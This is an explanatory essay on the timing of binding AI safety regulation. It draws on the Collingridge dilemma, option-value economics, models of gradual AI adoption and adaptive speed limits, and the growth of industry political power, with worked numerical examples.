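# When to impose binding safety requirements on AI developers: timing and commercial dependence

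## What makes a safety requirement early or late?

A binding safety requirement on an AI developer is a duty to reduce or disclose risk that a public authority can enforce by imposing a penalty or stopping an activity. For example, a law might require a company to test each new model for dangerous capabilities before release and let a regulator fine the company for skipping the test. Most of the argument about such duties concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and much of it is about timing. Some people want governments to act soon, before so much money and so many users depend on the products that nobody is willing to interrupt them. Others expect that rules written too soon will address the wrong risks.

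A voluntary commitment can have the same wording as a binding requirement. If a company breaks the commitment, customers may leave and newspapers may complain, but as a rule no official can fine the company or halt a release. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) makes this distinction for standards against AI systems that state falsehoods. Under an optional standard, a developer could have its system certified and display the certificate, and the scheme would depend on customers wanting truthful systems. A mandatory standard would cover every system in some domain by default, so people could trust a system there without looking for a certificate.

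A binding requirement that nobody can check is close to a voluntary one. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which governments license private regulators, who may have powers to fine AI companies, require audits and revoke licences. Companies see how much effort the regulator has put into testing before they decide how careful to be. Some take precautions only when the regulator has paid for good detection tools, and skip them when the regulator detects nothing, even though the rule is mandatory. This is a simulation with assumed numbers, but the basic point seems hard to dispute.

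### Early by what measure?

The year a safety requirement became law is little help in judging whether it was early or late unless one also knows what the industry looked like that year. Timing can also be measured by the capability of the models, in which case a rule is early if it takes effect before any model can do the dangerous thing it addresses.

The claim that rules get harder to impose as more money is at stake needs a different measure, commercial dependency, which means any reliance on continued AI deployment that makes interruption costly. On this measure, a rule is early if a regulator could still halt a product without much disruption. Neither the date nor the models' capability can substitute for this measure, because a very capable unreleased model may have no customers, while an old and fairly weak one may be part of the billing software of thousands of firms.

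Several groups can become dependent:

- Developers need the revenue, because they have signed for chips, data centres and salaries that they must pay for whether or not their models are running.
- Customers who have built a model into their own products face switching costs, which is to say the money, time or function they would lose by moving to another supplier.
- Users rearrange their work or their private lives around a system, and may lose the habit of managing without it.
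- Investors hold stakes whose value assumes that deployment will continue and grow.
- Governments that run the same models in their own offices would be interrupting themselves.

Economists call it lock-in when people stay with a product, supplier or technology, even though they would prefer another, because switching is too expensive or difficult. A firm can depend on AI without being locked in to any one developer. If it can replace one developer's model with a rival's in an afternoon, a regulator who suspends one of the developers does the firm little harm. A rule that stops both developers at once could do much more harm, because the firm may be unable to work without AI.

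### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard account of why timing matters comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. To avoid a technology's harms, he argued, people have to know that it causes or will cause them, and they have to be able to change it. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, people can change the technology but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

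*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) works through Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Now the problems are well known, but changing the car is very hard.

Collingridge called what happens in between entrenchment. Other technologies adapt to the new one, so changing it means changing them as well. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) links this to the economist Brian Arthur's later work on lock-in and lists the features that Collingridge thought made a technology inflexible: long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. He also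 described a loop he called the hedging circle, in which energy planners build extra supply in case demand grows, consumers adjust to it, demand grows, and the planners conclude that they were right to build. On this account, part of the entrenchment comes from investment made in anticipation of dependence.

Half of the dilemma is an argument against regulating early, although it is often quoted as an argument for it. If nobody can tell what the harms will be, an early rule is a guess, and Collingridge did not believe that better forecasting would fix this. He instead favoured decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. He also preferred options with low fixed costs, because less is lost if the choice is wrong. Genus and Stirling complain, fairly, that many writers cite the dilemma but few engage with this part of it.

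Croy makes a good objection to the remedy: being able to correct mistakes costs money, and somebody has to decide how much to spend on it. In 1908 nobody could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody knew there would be pollution to monitor. So the advice to stay flexible requires some of the foresight that Collingridge said was unavailable. Croy answers that ignorance is never so complete, that most technologies fall somewhere between total unpredictability and knowledge that comes too late, and that where they fall is an empirical question. An electric car in 1990 was new, but its effects were much easier to forecast than those of a car in 1908.

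The word "control" is also ambiguous. The entrenchment described so far is mostly physical and economic. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, puts more weight on politics: a technology acquires people with a stake in keeping it, and they obstruct attempts to restrain it. It counts technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support as parts of control. These need not all decline together. For example, a government may have more skilled inspectors than it had ten years ago but less political support for using them.

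### Winner on the first choice

Also in 1980, the American political theorist Langdon Winner made a related claim, without the part about ignorance. He wrote that choice is widest "the very first time a particular instrument, system, or technique is introduced". Choices then become fixed in equipment, investment and social habit, and the original flexibility is, for practical purposes, gone. For an AI developer, these three correspond quite well to its data centres, its shareholders' stakes and its users' routines.

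*Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) is mainly about who gains power from a technology. One of its cases is the mechanical tomato harvester, which University of California researchers developed from the late 1940s. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use one. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had disappeared. When Winner was writing, lawyers for farmworkers were suing the university over its spending on such research, but the suit could hardly bring back the small growers, whatever its merits.

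Winner separated the yes-or-no decision to adopt a technology from later choices about its design, and his examples of design choices make the 1980 claim look a bit too strong. Adding electronic sorters to the harvester well after its introduction again changed its effects on the balance of wealth and power. In the 1970s disabled Americans organised and drew attention to the buses, buildings and pavements that shut them out, and designers began to rebuild many things that had been standing for decades. Late change required expensive rebuilding, but it was still possible.

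The first moment isn't necessarily free of vested interests, either. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) cited Winner's sentence as the reason for studying six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, among the earliest legislative discussions of the subject. Twenty-one people testified, for about 15 hours in all, and by Leach's account they overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. This suggests that industry can be heavily involved from the start, though counting witnesses and analysing their narratives can't establish how much they swayed any senator.

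### How the argument reached AI

*Truthful AI* applied this reasoning to language models in 2021, when GPT-3 was a leading system and AI-written text was a small part of the economy. Evans and colleagues gave several reasons for working on standards immediately. There was little precedent to constrain the discussion, and few powerful actors had a vested interest in the rules for AI speech. Evans and colleagues thought this lack of vested interests made it possible to develop laws or norms without much pushback, but was unlikely to last as the technology spread. They also thought the core of the first standards might persist for decades, like a constitution.

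This was a forecast that relied on general research about path dependence and the stickiness of laws, without measurements of lobbying or political support. Evans and colleagues also recognised that if early standards last, bad ones will too. They worried that overregulation would be slow to undo, particularly where established companies lobby to keep rules that shut out new competitors. A developer that has built its products around a rule, and knows its rivals cannot easily meet it, has a commercial stake in that rule. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that legal change in response to new technology should be rare and modest, and that premature regulation may itself lock in early designs.

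Bova and colleagues make the ignorance problem more precise. In 2023 they thought new rules could still take effect before AI companies committed to a development strategy, and they described the EU's AI Act, then in draft and since passed, as more binding than American guidance for self-regulation. But in their model, whether regulation does more good than harm depends heavily on the risk of disaster from an unsafe company and on how much faster a company can move by neglecting safety, which are the quantities a government acting early is least likely to know. If the risk is low enough and the speed advantage large enough, regulators slow companies down for too little benefit.

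*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) describes the choice in much the same terms as Collingridge's book did forty-six years earlier. Acting early is easy but uncertain, while delay brings clarity at a higher cost. That is a reasonable summary of the dilemma, but it doesn't examine what "easy" and "cost" mean.

### Passing a rule, complying with it, preventing harm

A rule can be called "costly" because it is hard to get through a legislature, or because developers have to spend a great deal to comply, some of which they will pass on to customers. A delay can be called costly because people suffer harm that an earlier rule would have prevented. These are separate quantities, and an argument about one doesn't settle the others.

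Car exhaust shows that a safety rule can become easier to impose over time, even though delay means it prevents less harm in total. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a common pattern for pollution whose causes are reasonably well understood, in which millions of dirty cars go on the road before the clean-up starts. Advocates of control often lose the first round or two. As the number of miles driven goes up, it becomes easier to persuade people that the problem deserves a rule. Meanwhile, engineers demonstrate better ways of cutting emissions, which makes it easier to show that compliance is feasible at moderate cost. Waiting has made the rule easier to pass and cheaper to obey, the reverse of what a simple reading of Collingridge would predict. A rule for a large fleet may well prevent more pollution per year than a rule for a small one, but it still prevents less in total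 than if it had applied from the start, because it can't undo the pollution people have already breathed.

The 2021 truthfulness proposal resembles the previous case on compliance costs but differs on politics. Evans and colleagues expected political resistance to grow as language models spread, making rules harder to pass. They also expected high standards to become less costly to meet, since truthfulness should get easier to achieve as AI improves, and they suggested starting with undemanding standards and raising them later. On the political side, the political economist Steven Callander has offered a formal account of how an industry's power develops.

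We can't safely assume that AI will follow the same course as the car. The UCLA article counts its pollution cases as successes only if nature suffers no sudden collapse or irreversible damage while the rules catch up. It also puts AI in a different group, loosely defined technologies whose risks depend heavily on how people use them, where both knowledge and control tend to be poor.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes what can happen when that condition fails, using the example of a flaw in a widely used automated stock-trading tool. Regulators who step in early, on limited information, might prevent large economic losses. If they wait until they understand the flaw properly, the losses may already have spread from one institution to the next, and intervening may no longer help. By then a rule might be easy to pass, and perhaps even cheap to comply with,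 but it would prevent very little.

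## When is it worth waiting to learn before regulating?

Collingridge described the trade-off between regulating a technology early, when little is known about it, and regulating it late, when it is hard to change, but he gave no way of working out how long to wait. Economists had started on that problem a few years before his book, in studies of dams and wilderness. They began from the idea that an irreversible decision takes away the chance to decide differently later, and that this loss should be counted on top of the decision's price.

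### Option value

Suppose a government can build a dam in a wild valley or leave the valley alone, but doesn't know how much people will value the wilderness in twenty years. If it leaves the valley alone, it can still build the dam later, but if it builds the dam, it can't restore the valley. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that the government should be more reluctant to build than a comparison of average costs and benefits would suggest, so long as it expects to learn something in the meantime. Henry (1974) developed the same idea in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*.

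Leaving the valley alone has extra value, called option value, because it keeps a choice open until one knows more. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value to distinguish it from an older idea that depended on people disliking risk. Quasi-option value applies even to a government that cares only about average outcomes.

Waiting has option value only when a decision is irreversible and the decision-maker will know more later. If a government could remove a dam and restore the valley at no cost, it might as well build now. If it will know no more in twenty years than it does today, waiting won't improve its decision. The argument for holding back is most reliable for all-or-nothing choices, and it sometimes fails when the government can build a dam of any size. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* suggests that the argument holds more widely than economists had recognised, though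 not when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

### Two kinds of irreversibility

A regulator that holds back a product keeps the option of allowing it later, and one that holds back a rule keeps the option of never imposing it. People who want early rules and people who want late ones can therefore both appeal to option value, and they often do.

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), the economist Robert Pindyck pointed out that most of what firms spend on investment is sunk, meaning they can't get it back, and that they can usually delay investing while they wait for news about prices and costs. In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001), he modelled an environmental policy that also involves sunk costs and that addresses irreversible damage.

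Regulators deciding whether to make power stations install filters have a reason to wait, because the money spent on filters can't be recovered if the pollutant turns out to be harmless. They also have a reason to act now, because if the pollutant is harmful and never leaves the soil, each year of delay adds damage that no later rule can remove. In *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy*, Sims and Finnoff (2014) say that the best response when both risks are present depends on two thresholds, one environmental and one economic.

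Pindyck's reason for waiting, that compliance costs are sunk, applies quite strongly to a law that makes a developer rebuild its data centres to resist theft, because the developer would spend a lot of money that it could not recover if the law were repealed. It hardly applies at all to a law that makes a developer publish its safety tests, since that law costs little to obey and a legislature can repeal it.

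### A worked example

The following example has two periods and no discounting, so a gain next period counts as much as a gain now. A technology has a 0.75 probability of being safe and a 0.25 probability of being harmful. Deploying it yields 10 per period if it is safe and −20 per period if it is harmful. Deploying it for one period without knowing which it is therefore yields 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−20) = 2.5 on average.

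"Deploying now" means the regulator allows the product and leaves any intervention until later. "Waiting" means the regulator holds the product back for one period, which is itself an early binding rule.

- Deploy now and stop after bad news. The first period is worth 2.5. By the end of it everyone knows the truth, so in the second period a safe technology carries on and a harmful one stops: 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 0 = 7.5. The total is 10.
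- Wait while the truth emerges by itself. The first period yields nothing and the second yields 7.5, as before. The total is 7.5.
- Deploy now with no way of stopping. Bad news makes no difference, so each period is worth 2.5. The total is 5.
- Wait when nobody can learn anything without deployment. The first period yields nothing, and then the regulator faces the same gamble, worth 2.5. The total is 2.5.

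| Can the regulator stop deployment later? | How does the truth come out? | Deploy now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | With time alone | 10 | 7.5 | Deploy |
| Yes | Only through use | 10 | 2.5 | Deploy |
| No | With time alone | 5 | 7.5 | Wait |
| No | Only through use | 5 | 2.5 | Deploy |

Waiting is better than deploying at once only when deployment is irreversible and the truth emerges with time alone, which are Arrow and Fisher's conditions. In that case, waiting is worth 7.5 with the prospect of learning and 2.5 without it, so the option value is 5. Waiting gives up the first period's 2.5, which leaves the regulator a net gain of 2.5. A regulator who overlooked learning would compare 5 from deploying at once with 2.5 from waiting, and would deploy.

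These answers depend on the chance that the technology is safe. In the row where waiting is better, it stops being better once that chance reaches 0.8. If the chance is only 0.6 and it becomes clear with time whether the technology is safe, waiting is better even when the regulator could stop deployment later. Waiting is then worth 6 and deploying 4.

### Why adoption might be slow

An economy doesn't adopt a technology all at once. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (working paper 2023, journal article 2024), Acemoglu and Lensman modelled the choice for many sectors over several decades. Each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology has some probability of leading to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have harmful uses across many sectors. Their examples for AI include disinformation, mass unemployment and AI-aided cyberattacks.

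If the disaster comes, every sector that uses the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become. Some sectors can then go back to the old technology, but others cannot. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest secondary education as an example of the latter, since schools may be unable to get rid of language models even if it becomes clear that they harm learning.

Nobody knows at the outset whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it a little less likely. In one numerical example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20 per cent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. The chance falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3 per cent after 40.

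This is why they find that adoption should be gradual. If every sector switched on the first day and the disaster came, half of the economy would be stuck, on their numbers. It is better to start with the sectors where damage would be smallest and add others as the danger recedes. When the new technology suits all sectors equally well, a sector should switch once

N − O > m × [ O/(r − h) + (D − 1)N/(r − g) ].

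O and N are the sector's yearly output with the old and new technologies, so the left side is what it gains this year by switching. On the right, m is the yearly chance that the disaster strikes and leaves the sector stuck. The brackets contain what a stuck sector loses, which is the old technology's output from then on plus the damage in excess of what the new technology produces. D is the damage as a multiple of output, r is the rate at which people discount the future, and h and g are the growth rates of the old and new technologies. As years pass without a disaster, m falls and N rises further above O, so sectors with higher and higher D pass the test.

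Surprisingly, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, even though its benefits are larger. The damage to a stuck sector grows at the same rate as the technology, g, for ever, so a permanent loss counts for its present yearly size divided by r − g, where r is the discount rate. Acemoglu and Lensman set r at 4 per cent. The loss then counts for about 71 times its present yearly size if g is 2.6 per cent, and 500 times if g is 3.8 per cent. A few years' delay, meanwhile, only slightly reduces benefits that last so long. Full adoption takes about 40 years at the slower growth rate and almost 60 at the faster one.

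Faster growth doesn't delay adoption in every sector. With the paper's numbers in the condition above, the safest sectors switch after about 9 years if the technology grows faster and about 18 if it grows more slowly. Adoption of the faster-growing technology falls behind only later. The result also depends on damage being large. If a stuck sector still produced more than it destroyed, faster growth could be a reason to speed up adoption.

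It would be a mistake to read the 60-year figure as a forecast, because it comes from a growth rate only 0.2 percentage points below the discount rate, where the formula is most sensitive. It also assumes damage of between one and five times a sector's output, and a disaster probability that Acemoglu and Lensman got by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk. They acknowledge that nobody knows these values with any confidence. Even if one distrusts all of the numbers, I would still keep the ordering, in which the most dangerous and least reversible uses should come last.

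### Taxes and sector limits

Without regulation, firms in this model adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, a social media company may profit from using AI in a way that spreads disinformation, while other people bear most of the damage.

A tax can correct this completely if the government sets each sector's tax equal to the expected harm its firms impose on others. The tax is higher in sectors that are more likely to get stuck. It eventually falls to zero only if society learns about the disaster faster than the technology grows, because otherwise the technology's increasing capability outweighs the increasing reassurance about its safety.

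Such a tax requires the government to know a great deal about each sector. A single rate for the whole economy is simpler, but whatever the rate, firms switch in the order of their own likely losses. A single rate therefore produces the right result only if the sectors most dangerous to society are also the ones where firms themselves stand to lose most.

As an alternative, Acemoglu and Lensman consider barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaving the rest unrestricted. They prove that some such limit is better than no regulation, at least when sectors differ only in the damage they risk and firms in every sector bear only part of that damage. The limit usually falls short of the ideal, and combining it with a single tax generally works better than using either alone. The sector limit seems to me the most useful part of the paper for deciding when to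 regulate AI. An early rule that covers only the most dangerous uses sacrifices little benefit, because a careful planner would have delayed those uses anyway.

### Learning through use

In their model, Acemoglu and Lensman assume, mostly for simplicity, that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether every sector has adopted the technology or none has. Gans (2024) changes this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* and reaches different advice on many points.

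The worked example above is a version of Gans's model, which has two periods. A planner chooses what share of the economy adopts AI in the first period. If AI is harmful, the chance that the harm shows by the end of that period equals the share that adopted. The planner therefore learns nothing if nobody adopts AI, and finds out for certain whether it is harmful if everybody does. This is learning by doing, as opposed to what Gans calls lab learning, in which evidence arrives whether or not anybody adopts.

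When the planner can reverse adoption, learning by doing is a reason to adopt more in the first period, sometimes even at an expected loss in that period. Suppose the technology in the worked example has a 0.6 chance of being safe. Deployment then loses 2 on average in the first period (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20) but gains 6 on average in the second, when only a safe technology continues, for a total of 4. A planner who holds back never gets the evidence that might have justified deployment, and so gains nothing.

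When the planner can't reverse adoption, the effect of being able to learn depends on the planner's expectations. An optimist, who would have adopted anyway, has a reason to protect part of the economy by delaying adoption there until there is some evidence. A pessimist, who would have stayed out, may have a reason to adopt a little to get that evidence.

The planner in the original example, with a 0.75 chance of safety, is an optimist, and the best first-period share turns out to be three quarters:

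- The first period is worth 0.75 × 2.5, or about 1.9.
- If the technology is safe, the planner expands to full deployment in the second period, which contributes 0.75 × 10 = 7.5.
- If it is harmful, there is a three-in-four chance that the harm shows. The planner is then stuck at three-quarters scale and loses 15. Otherwise the planner expands by mistake and loses 20. This contributes 0.25 × (0.75 × (−15) + 0.25 × (−20)), or about −4.1.

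The total is about 5.3, slightly better than the 5 from deploying everywhere at once and much better than the 2.5 from waiting.

### What separates the two models

The main difference is that Acemoglu and Lensman assume the flow of evidence doesn't depend on adoption, so adopting early teaches us nothing extra. Gans assumes that it does, which means we learn less if we delay. He shows that if he puts their kind of learning into his own model, he reaches their conclusion that when adoption is irreversible, learning either delays it or leaves it unchanged.

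Whether adoption can be reversed also matters. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector has a fixed chance of getting stuck with the technology, whereas Gans treats fully reversible and fully irreversible adoption as separate cases. If adoption is irreversible and the planner is optimistic, the best policy in both models is more cautious than it would be with no prospect of learning. Their conclusions differ when adoption is reversible or the planner is pessimistic. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that damage grows with capability, which drives the result about faster technologies, but this model of Gans's does not include that assumption.

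For AI, how much developers can learn in the lab probably depends on the harm. Gans thinks lab learning works well for products that behave in the lab much as they do in the world, such as medicines and building materials, and less well where the harm depends on how people respond. A developer can test before release whether a model can break into a computer network. Testing whether a generation of pupils will learn less is much harder, because that depends on what pupils, teachers and examiners do once they all have the model.

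Gans's model of experimentation also favours rapid adoption, because it assumes that the chance of finding a harm rises only in proportion to the number of users. If a trial on one per cent of users would reveal most of what full deployment would, his argument supports the trial but gives little reason to deploy more widely. His assumption is closer to the truth for harms that are rare or that appear only when everyone uses a product at once.

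The value of waiting also depends on who waits because, as Gans notes, a country can learn from adoption elsewhere. A small country that holds a product back for two years may learn a good deal while other countries bear the risk. If every country did the same, there would be nothing to learn from, and he expects this to lead to too little experimentation overall.

### Bans, taxes, liability and broken promises

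*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024) also assumes that people discover harms through use. In it, two versions of a technology compete for researchers and users, and either may be harmful. The paper compares four ways a regulator can respond when one proves harmful: ban research on it, ban its use, tax its use, or make firms pay afterwards for the damage.

In the model's main case, a harmful version is not worth using now but would be after one more round of improvement. Banning research does worst, because it prevents the improvement while leaving the harmful version in use. Banning use stops the harmful version but also blocks an improved version that would be worth having. A tax equal to the harm allows the improved version. Liability does at least as well as the tax, because firms have to account for harms they only suspect, whereas the tax in the model applies only to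 proven harms.

This ranking applies to moderate harms. Gans accepts that the case for bans becomes stronger if the damage is greater than any likely improvement could offset. Liability also becomes less effective when the damage exceeds what a firm can pay. It still comes out ahead when he includes such a limit, but the damage from a catastrophe would exceed the limit by much more than in his main case. Even a liability law has to be in place before the harm occurs, because it changes a firm's decisions only if the firm expects to pay.

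Gans also noticed the problem of time inconsistency, which he left for later work. A policy is time-inconsistent if it was best when the government announced it but is no longer the government's preferred choice when the time comes to carry it out. Suppose a technology produces benefits worth 10 and damage worth 15, so the regulator bans its use, hoping that researchers will switch to a safer alternative. Some of them keep improving it until its benefits reach 20, while the damage stays at 15. Lifting the ban now yields a net gain of 5, so a regulator who considers only the future will lift it. Researchers who foresee this have no reason to switch, so the ban fails even without lobbying.

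The same problem can affect a promise to stop deployment after bad news, and the figure of 10 in the worked example depends on that promise. In the example, the regulator would want to keep the promise because a harmful technology yields minus 20 and stopping yields zero. But if customers have come to rely on the technology so heavily that stopping would yield minus 25, the regulator will prefer to let the harm continue. Deployment was reversible when the regulator approved it, but commercial dependence has made it irreversible. Gans makes a similar point about policymakers who cannot commit to withdrawing a technology they know to be harmful.

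### Speed limits

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine learning by doing and learning by waiting in one model. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale it back down. The firm learns both as the scale rises and as time passes. These two kinds of learning can interact. For example, a side effect might appear only after enough people have used a product for long enough.

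The firm may know more about the danger than the regulator does, and the regulator doesn't know how much more. The firm is also more willing than society to take risks, either because it bears only part of the harm or because it gets an outsized share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know exactly how much more willing the firm is.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. In each period the regulator sets a maximum scale that the firm may not exceed, and the firm pays nothing for staying below it. The maximum can rise but never falls, since nobody can undo past scaling. How much it rises depends on the evidence so far. The regulator chooses the maximum by working out how quickly it would scale the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information.

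Their first theorem is that no policy has a better worst case than the adaptive speed limit. A policy's worst case is the combination of the firm's private knowledge and appetite for risk that would turn out worst for society. Since the firm may know no more than the regulator, no policy can guarantee a better result than the regulator would get by running the technology itself. The speed limit guarantees that much. If the firm scales right up to the limit, it does what the regulator would have done. If it stops short, it has seen something worrying or is waiting for more evidence, and since it is keener to scale than society is, a slowdown that suits the firm suits society as well.

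This argument would fail for a firm that is more risk-averse than society. A company worried about lawsuits might stop well below the limit even when everyone else would benefit if it continued. A worst-case guarantee is also a cautious standard, and a regulator who knew a lot about a particular firm might do better on average with another policy.

The second theorem concerns time consistency. Other policies can match the speed limit's guarantee by combining the same maximum with taxes and rebates below it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, for a technology with a finite number of possible scales, the regulator would later want to rewrite every one of these policies. One reason they give is that the firm may behave strategically to influence future rules. Another is that the regulator may learn enough to rule out some of the dangers the policy guarded against, so that its precautions look wasteful.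 The regulator may also lose the incentive to follow through once the technology has grown. Only the speed limit avoids all of these problems, because at every point it is what the regulator would choose if it were starting afresh.

The theorems don't establish where to set the limit. The model treats scale as a single number, whereas real regulators would have to choose between measuring users, computing power or some form of capability, which can change independently. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave the level, the decision-maker and the enforcement to democratic debate. They also judge, with hindsight, that a 2023 open letter's call for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because people learned a great deal from continued scaling without significant harm. Their results still hold if slow scaling also gives safety researchers time to reduce the danger.

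In the model, regulating early does not rule out waiting to learn. A speed limit applies from the first period, before anyone knows whether the technology is dangerous, and how quickly it loosens then depends on the evidence.

### A regulator whose power shrinks

In all of these models, the regulator stays as powerful as it was at the start. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner can keep a sector closed for as long as it likes. Gans's planner can withdraw a reversible technology as soon as bad news arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo's limit carries an infinite penalty in every period, however large the firm has become. Their second theorem establishes that a regulator would still want to enforce the limit, but not that it would still be able to.

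In the worked example, suppose that after bad news the regulator manages to stop deployment only with probability q, perhaps because the industry has gained enough political influence to resist. A harmful technology then continues with probability 1 − q, causing a loss of 20 in the second period if it does. Deploying now is worth 10 − 0.25 × (1 − q) × 20, which is 5 + 5q. If the truth would come out even without deployment, waiting is worth 7.5, so deploying first is better only if q is above one half. A regulator who expects to fail to stop a harmful product more often than not should therefore hold the product back at the start.

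If people can learn only through use, waiting is worth 2.5, and with these numbers deploying now is better even when q is zero. If the loss is 40 a period instead of 20, deploying now is worth 10q − 5 and never deploying is worth zero. Deploying now is then better than never deploying only if q is above one half, even though people have no other way to learn.

q does not fall as deployment spreads in any of the models. Acemoglu and Lensman come closest, since political resistance could be one reason a sector gets stuck with the technology, but they assume that each sector's chance of getting stuck doesn't depend on how many others have adopted it. If each new sector made it harder to withdraw the technology elsewhere, the best pace of adoption would presumably be slower than in their model. A tax based only on the harm within each sector would then be too low, because it would leave out the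 effect on the regulator's ability to act in other sectors.

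## Does an industry become harder to regulate as it grows?

In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) describes the regulation of a new industry as a race between policymakers, who are trying to learn what the rules should be, and firms, which are acquiring the power to block them.

Like Gans, Callander assumes that policymakers learn about most harms only through use. More use also makes the industry bigger, which gives it more influence over politicians, and it uses that influence to keep regulators out. Policymakers therefore lose power as they learn, and by the time they know which rule to impose, they may be unable to impose it. If everyone knew the right rule on the first day, the government could act before the industry gained that influence.

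### Votes, money and a message

Politicians need votes, and they listen to people who can deliver them. According to Callander, an industry's ability to do so depends on four things:

- Numbers: how many voters work for the industry, its suppliers and its customers.
- Message: how sympathetic the public is.
- Money.
- Coverage: whether its voters live in places where the electoral system makes them count.

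An industry's money, numbers and coverage don't all grow in proportion to its sales. A developer with enormous revenue and a few thousand staff in one city has money but hardly any votes. If it then builds data centres in thirty states and sells to every hospital and bank, it gains numbers and coverage too. Still, money alone can make a young industry politically prominent. Callander points to cryptocurrency firms, which used their high market valuations to become the largest political contributors in the 2024 US elections. Their example shows how fast an industry can start spending on politics, but not what the spending achieved.

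Callander takes his view of politics from Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson argued that anyone predicting a political outcome should look more at the organised groups on each side than at opinion polls. Suppose a safety rule is worth $10 a year to each of 100 million people and costs five developers $100 million each. The public gains $1 billion and the developers lose $500 million, so the rule is worth having. But few people will write to a senator over $10, while each developer has a strong reason to hire lobbyists.

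Olson's point doesn't establish that growth makes regulation harder, because the firms were also few and the public scattered when the industry was small. Growth does raise the sum each firm stands to lose, but it can also create organised opponents. If AI takes work from translators or actors, each of them has far more than $10 at stake, and they may already have a union. Callander's race includes only one growing interest group, and a real race would probably have several.

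### What the lost power is worth

In the worked example from the previous section, deploying first was worth 5 + 5q, where q is the chance that the regulator manages to stop a harmful product. Waiting was worth 7.5 if time alone would reveal whether the product was harmful.

Suppose q is 0.3. Deploying first is then worth 6.5, whereas a regulator certain of being able to stop would get 10. Secure authority to stop is therefore worth 3.5 if deployment would happen anyway, but only 2.5 if the regulator would otherwise hold the product back, which is worth 7.5.

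Callander's claim is that q falls as deployment spreads. He puts no numbers on this, but the example can supply some. Let the regulator allow the product in a share *a* of the economy, and let q equal 1 − *a*, so that stopping is certain when nobody uses the product and impossible when everybody does. The straight line is only an assumption of convenience. If an attempt to stop fails, the product stays in use at the scale it has reached. When the truth comes out with time alone, the total is

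7.5 + 2.5*a* − 5*a*².

The best share to deploy is one quarter, which yields about 7.8, compared with 5 for full deployment. A small launch is worth slightly more than waiting because the regulator keeps most of its power.

To include learning through use, suppose the chance of discovering the harm also equals *a*, as in Gans's model. The chance that the regulator both discovers the harm and stops it is then *a*(1 − *a*). This is zero when nobody uses the product, because the regulator can't discover the harm, and also when everybody does, because the regulator can't stop it. It is highest, at one in four, when half the economy uses the product.

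The best share overall is about 71 per cent, which yields about 6, because the technology in this example is probably safe and people lose a lot by not having it. If the regulator's authority were secure, it could allow the product everywhere and still stop it after discovering any harm, for a total of 10. A careful regulator would therefore have a reason to approve products faster if the industry could bind itself not to resist later.

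### Why policies outlast their reasons

In *Policy Persistence*, a 1995 working paper published as a journal article in 1999, Coate and Morris identified a gap in the common explanation that policies last because the groups that benefit defend them. A group strong enough to defend a subsidy should have been strong enough to win it in the first place. In that case, the earlier decision to introduce the subsidy does not explain why it exists today, because the subsidy would exist even if no earlier government had introduced it.

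Coate and Morris argue that firms spend money to take advantage of a policy, can't get that money back, and from then on will pay more to keep the policy. In their model, a single firm chooses between two lines of business, one of which the government may favour. The following numbers satisfy their conditions. The firm earns 10 a period in its old business. In the new one, it earns 16 with the favourable policy and 5 without it. Switching in either direction costs 4.

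- Before the firm has moved, the policy is worth 2 to it, because it would earn 16, less 4 for moving, instead of 10.
- After the firm has moved, the policy is worth 10 to it. With the policy it earns 16, and without it the firm would pay 4 to go back and earn 10.

The difference of 8 is twice the cost of moving, because the firm has already paid to arrive and would have to pay again to leave.

The official also asks for less once the firm has moved. Suppose the policy costs citizens 16 a period. Adopting it before the firm moves makes society as a whole 14 poorer, while keeping it afterward makes society only 6 poorer, because scrapping it would waste money on moving back. An official who values a dollar of political contributions as much as a dollar of society's wealth would want at least 14 to adopt the policy, but the firm would offer at most 2. The official is no more corrupt after the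 move, but would want only 6 to keep the policy, and the firm would pay up to 10. If moving cost nothing, the official would want 10 and the firm would offer 6 in both cases, so the earlier policy would make no difference.

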